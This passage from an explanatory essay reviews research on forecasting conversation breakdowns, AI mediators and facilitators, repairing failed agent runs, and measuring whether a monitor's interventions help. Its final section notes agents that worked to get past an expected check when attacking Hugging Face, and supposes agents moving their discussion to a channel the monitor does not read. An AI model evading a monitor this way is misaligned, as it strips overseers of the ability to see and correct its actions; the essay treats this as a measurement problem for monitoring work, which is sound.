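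Later forecasting models use more of the discussion. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) observed that language models are better at continuing a discussion than at predicting how it will end. They trained a model on real discussions because models without this training tended to avoid writing insults. The trained model writes five different continuations of a discussion. A second model reads each one together with the real beginning and judges whether the discussion turns hostile. The majority verdict is the forecast.

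On Wikipedia discussions, this raised accuracy from 64.5 to 71.4 per cent. On exchanges from the Reddit forum Change My View, accuracy reached 93.8 per cent when the models also received labels for the tone of each turn. The calm exchanges in that set ended with a reply that had changed someone's mind, so the test compares the best replies with the worst and leaves out ordinary ones.

Both figures also apply only to the last turn, when any attack was certain to come next. No live monitor has that advantage. Given only the first four turns of a Wikipedia discussion, the best version was right 64.9 per cent of the time, and given the first two, 56.4 per cent. That early, the continuations improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

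This kind of test is common. For example, *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) uses a language model to summarise how a discussion on the programming site GitHub has developed, then makes a forecast from the summary. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly tested large language models on summaries or full dialogues, not turn by turn. It also argues that these models are too slow and expensive for busy platforms.

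### Waiting to see whether tension subsides

In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) tested forecasting models that run after every comment, using 20,576 discussions from Change My View. The best existing model caught 76.1 per cent of the discussions that ended in an attack, on average 3.9 comments before the attack, but it also raised an alarm in 34.3 per cent of those that stayed calm.

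Nine volunteers did the same task as a game, in which they either raised an alarm or uncovered the next comment. In their second round, they raised false alarms in 16 per cent of calm discussions, compared with 36 per cent for the model on the same sample, but they missed more attacks. On average they raised the alarm at a lower estimated risk than the model did, so they weren't simply waiting for stronger signs. They seem to have recognised which tense moments would pass.

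Kim and colleagues imitated this by having a language model write ten possible next replies whenever the forecaster was about to raise an alarm. If at least eight of the ten were calm, the forecaster waited for the next real comment and decided again. False alarms fell from 34.3 to 26.7 per cent, but so did the share of attacks caught, from 76.1 to 68.4 per cent. Half of the test discussions were hostile, so the two changes cancelled out and accuracy stayed at 70.9 per cent. Voting among simulated replies, much as in the 2025 method, did not improve accuracy in this test.

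A stricter threshold could have produced most of the improvement. With the best threshold, chosen using the test results, the original model caught 66.8 per cent of attacks at the same false alarm rate of 26.7 per cent. Waiting selectively caught only 1.6 percentage points more.

Waiting is a better trade where breakdowns are rare. If 20 conversations in 1,000 break down, waiting avoids about 74 false alarms and misses one or two more breakdowns. That still leaves about 262 false alarms and 14 justified ones. False alarms matter to the people who see them. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) describes ConvoWizard, a tool that shows participants how likely their discussion is to derail and whether their draft reply would make things worse. Kim and colleagues cite a user study of such forecasts in which 62 per cent of users called false alarms a common problem.

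All of these discussions were between people, and the forecasters would probably work poorly on agents. They detect signs of hostility, and agents seldom insult one another. The supplier exchange ended with "those are fair points", which a forecaster of personal attacks would classify as calm. To forecast that kind of breakdown, researchers would need conversations labeled for objections that an agent dropped without an answer.

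However, forecasting a breakdown by writing continuations may work better for conversations between agents than between people. A model that continues a human discussion has to guess what the participants would write, whereas a developer can rerun the agents themselves from the current turn several times and count how often they break down.

### A mediator in simulated negotiations

A good forecast is useful only if acting on it helps. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether intervening helps. Language models played all the participants in six negotiations, such as one between a drug company and a health insurer over a contract. Some negotiations had no mediator, some had a generic AI mediator with simple instructions, and some had a "social" AI mediator designed around theories of mediation.

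After each turn, the social mediator rates how urgently the conversation needs help with misunderstandings, emotions, faulty reasoning or poor communication. If the rating passes a threshold, the mediator considers three ways of responding and uses the one it rates highest. Speaking always has a drawback, because the mediator takes a turn that one of the parties would have had.

GPT-4.1 estimated each party's stance on each topic as the negotiation went on and scored the agreement between parties from 0 to 1. The table shows how much agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over 30 negotiations.

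| How the parties negotiate | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating one another | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator helped when the parties competed. When they put off the difficult topics and settled the easy ones, it reduced the gain by about four points, and progress per turn spent on a topic fell by more than half. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. They report no margin of error for the averages, though, and some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the mediators' messages and measured their effect in these runs.

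The social mediator reacted sooner than the generic one after agreement began to fall. Its average delay in the competitive negotiations was 3.7, compared with 16.0 for the generic mediator, though the paper defines the delay in turns and reports it in seconds. Reacting quickly isn't enough, however, since the fastest of three models tested as mediator in one scenario produced the smallest gain in agreement, 4.7 points compared with 9.0 and 9.3 for the other two.

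Agreement is also a doubtful goal. Liu and colleagues observe that good mediation can reveal hidden disagreements, which lowers the score at first. In the supplier exchange, an intervention that led the compliance agent to repeat its objection would reduce agreement but might save the purchase.

### Fewer interruptions in groups of people

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, tested AI facilitators in live text chats among three people. Each group discussed a political question, negotiated how to divide some money and chose a charity, with five to ten minutes for each task. In the first study, 144 groups had a facilitator that followed instructions the researchers had written for each task. In the second, 154 groups had a facilitator that used the same 53 rules for every task. A language model had generated those rules from the first study's conversations and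 participants' ratings.

Many of the facilitator's learned rules are about when to stay silent, for example while people are exchanging messages quickly or when one participant has just asked another a question. The facilitator starts drafting as soon as a message arrives. If somebody writes again before it has finished, it discards the draft and starts over so that it doesn't reply to a conversation that has moved on.

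With the learned rules, the facilitator wrote 24.7 per cent fewer messages, and participants' ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. Psychological safety, the main measure, rose only from 4.62 to 4.67, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Participants had complained that the first facilitator was pushy, so some of its messages were probably needless interruptions that did slight harm.

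The quieter facilitator may also have made groups less likely to agree on a charity. The share that did fell from 88.2 to 83.8 per cent. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few groups the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 3.

The comparison has two larger weaknesses. Liu and colleagues didn't randomly assign groups to the two facilitators, and people in the second study expected less of AI facilitators before they started. The results suggest that one facilitator caused less friction than the other, but they can't show that either was better than having none, because every group had a facilitator. In earlier experiments the paper cites, AI facilitation rarely improved consensus, although people tended to prefer having it.

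### Repairing a run

With agents, a developer can undo the latest steps as well as add a message. Dubey tested this on single agents that used tools to gather facts and calculate totals. Simple programs checked whether an agent's total matched the data it had received and whether it had made all the necessary tool calls. These checks flagged 55 wrong runs out of 120. Dubey then returned each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue from there under different conditions.

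The agent succeeded in 16 per cent of cases when it simply tried again, and in 45 per cent when it also received a message naming the check it had failed. A general request to check its work led to success in 36 per cent of cases. Messages giving the details of the error had the same success rate, even though nearly half of them contained the correct total. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, only naming the failed check was clearly better than simply trying again.

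With the repairs, overall success rose from 52 to 73 per cent, and each run needed about one extra model call on average. The checks flagged none of the 63 correct runs, so the repairs couldn't have made any of them wrong. Dubey's statistical monitor raised false alarms in 17 per cent of those correct runs. The experiment doesn't show how repairs would have affected the runs it wrongly flagged.

Retrying also doesn't help when the cause lies outside the agent. In a smaller test with 25 live runs, retries fixed most cases where an agent had drifted from its goal. But if a tool was broken, the agent got the same faulty result again, and the monitor could only end the run early. In a group, a comparable problem would be a majority that puts the same pressure on the dissenter at each retry.

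### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm after turn 6 of the supplier exchange and requests the current certificate. The agents find that it has expired and order from Birch. The log shows an alarm followed by a sound purchase, as it would if the alarm had been unnecessary. To know whether the intervention helped, the company would have to compare this outcome with what would have happened without the intervention, which it cannot observe.

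| Without the intervention | With the intervention | What the log shows | What the intervention did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | No breakdown | Alarm, no breakdown | Prevented a breakdown |
| No breakdown | No breakdown | Alarm, no breakdown | Interrupted needlessly |
| Breakdown | Breakdown | Alarm, breakdown | Failed to help |
| No breakdown | Breakdown | Alarm, breakdown | Caused a breakdown |

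A more effective intervention makes the monitor look worse, because each breakdown it prevents looks like a false alarm in the log. Suppose a monitor raises 50 alarms, and 30 of those conversations would have broken down. If the interventions prevent 20 of these breakdowns and cause no new ones, the log shows 10 breakdowns and 40 apparent false alarms, although only 20 alarms were false. A company that trained its next monitor on this log would be training it to classify 20 dangerous conversations as safe.

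An intervention can also appear to work when the situation would have improved without it. In the discussions studied by Kim and colleagues, the estimated risk fell right after 55 per cent of the moments at which the standard forecaster would have raised an alarm, although the forecaster had taken no action. If a moderator had stepped in each time, more than half of the interventions would have appeared to work. One measure in *PROMEDIATE* has this weakness because it compares the trend in agreement over the five turns before and after the mediator speaks. The same problem arises with failed runs, since some succeed on a second attempt without any advice, as Dubey's 16 per cent shows.

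### Withholding interventions at random

One remedy is for a program to choose at random, each time the monitor raises an alarm, whether to intervene or only record that it would have. The two groups of conversations should then be alike on average except for the intervention, so any difference in breakdowns beyond chance is its effect. The conversations without intervention also show how many alarms were justified. If 24 of 40 break down, an estimated 60 per cent of alarms are justified, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 45 to 75 per cent.

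Withholding an intervention is acceptable only where a breakdown does little harm or something else prevents the harm. In the supplier exchange, the company could withhold the message asking for the certificate but still hold every large order for approval. It would count how often the agents tried to order from Alder without a valid certificate, while the approval step kept faulty seals from arriving. Nobody should withhold an intervention that might stop agents from breaking into another company's systems.

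Conversations can also affect one another. If two teams share a message board, a correction in one conversation may reach the other, so the difference between them shrinks even though the correction worked. The company would then have to randomise whole groups of connected teams, which leaves fewer independent cases to compare.

### Running the same prefix again

A developer can also save the agents' state when the alarm goes off and rerun them from that point many times, with and without the intervention.

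Suppose the developer saves the supplier exchange after turn 6 and runs it 100 times each way. Without the intervention, the agents order from Alder without a valid certificate in 60 runs. With a message asking for the certificate, they do so in 35. The difference is 25 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.068,

or 6.8 points. The 95 per cent interval is 25 ± 1.96 × 6.8, or about 12 to 38 points. The message almost certainly helps at this prefix, and on average it takes four such messages to prevent one breakdown, though the true number could be anywhere from about three to nine. With 20 runs each way and the same percentages, the interval would be −5 to 55 points, and the message might do nothing at all.

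The difference is a net effect. The message may have prevented 25 breakdowns per 100 runs and caused none, or prevented 35 and caused 10. Comparing the two sets of runs can't show which happened, because no single run can be observed both with and without the message.

The runs without the intervention have to be new, since the original ending is only one of many possible endings and the developer may have chosen the conversation because it ended badly. Adding a third set of runs with a neutral message, such as a request to continue, also helps because any interruption may change what the agents write next. Dubey's general request to check the work served a similar purpose.

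More runs give a more precise answer for this prefix but no information about others. To evaluate the monitor as a whole, the developer needs many prefixes at which it raised an alarm, including some where the conversation was going well. Suppose there are 16 alarms at prefixes like the one above and 49 at prefixes where the conversation was going well. If each of the 16 messages lowers the risk of a breakdown by 25 percentage points, together they prevent four breakdowns on average. If each of the 49 unnecessary messages raises the risk by four points, together they cause about two, which cancels about half of the benefit.

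Reruns can't recreate the outside world as it was. Alder may have renewed its certificate since then, or an outside company's agent may answer differently. The developer can replay recorded tool results, but only for requests the agents made the first time. If the intervention leads an agent to write to Alder, the developer has to invent the reply, because none was recorded. That invented reply may decide whether the intervention appears to work. The developer must also disconnect the real ordering system, or 200 reruns could place many orders.

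Agents that keep notes between conversations also complicate reruns, because each rerun has to start with the notes the agent had at the time, not those it wrote afterwards. Even then, the reruns cover only the rest of one conversation. They can't show whether supporting the compliance agent this time will help it hold firm next month, or whether it will start to rely on the monitor to raise objections.

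With human participants, it is even harder to know what would have happened without a facilitator. Liu and colleagues consider simulations of people too unreliable to show this, which is one reason they tested their facilitator in live groups.

### Agents that know about the monitor

After an intervention, the agents also know that something is reading their messages, and they may behave differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to get past a check they expected, but there was no comparison group that expected none, so the size of the effect is unknown.

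The developer could measure this by running the same prefix another 100 times and telling the agents that a monitor is reading the conversation, but never intervening. If 45 of these runs broke down, compared with 60 without the notice, the notice alone would account for an estimated 15 of the 25 points. The notice could instead lead agents to move their discussion to a channel that the monitor doesn't read, so the developer would have to record every channel the agents can use.
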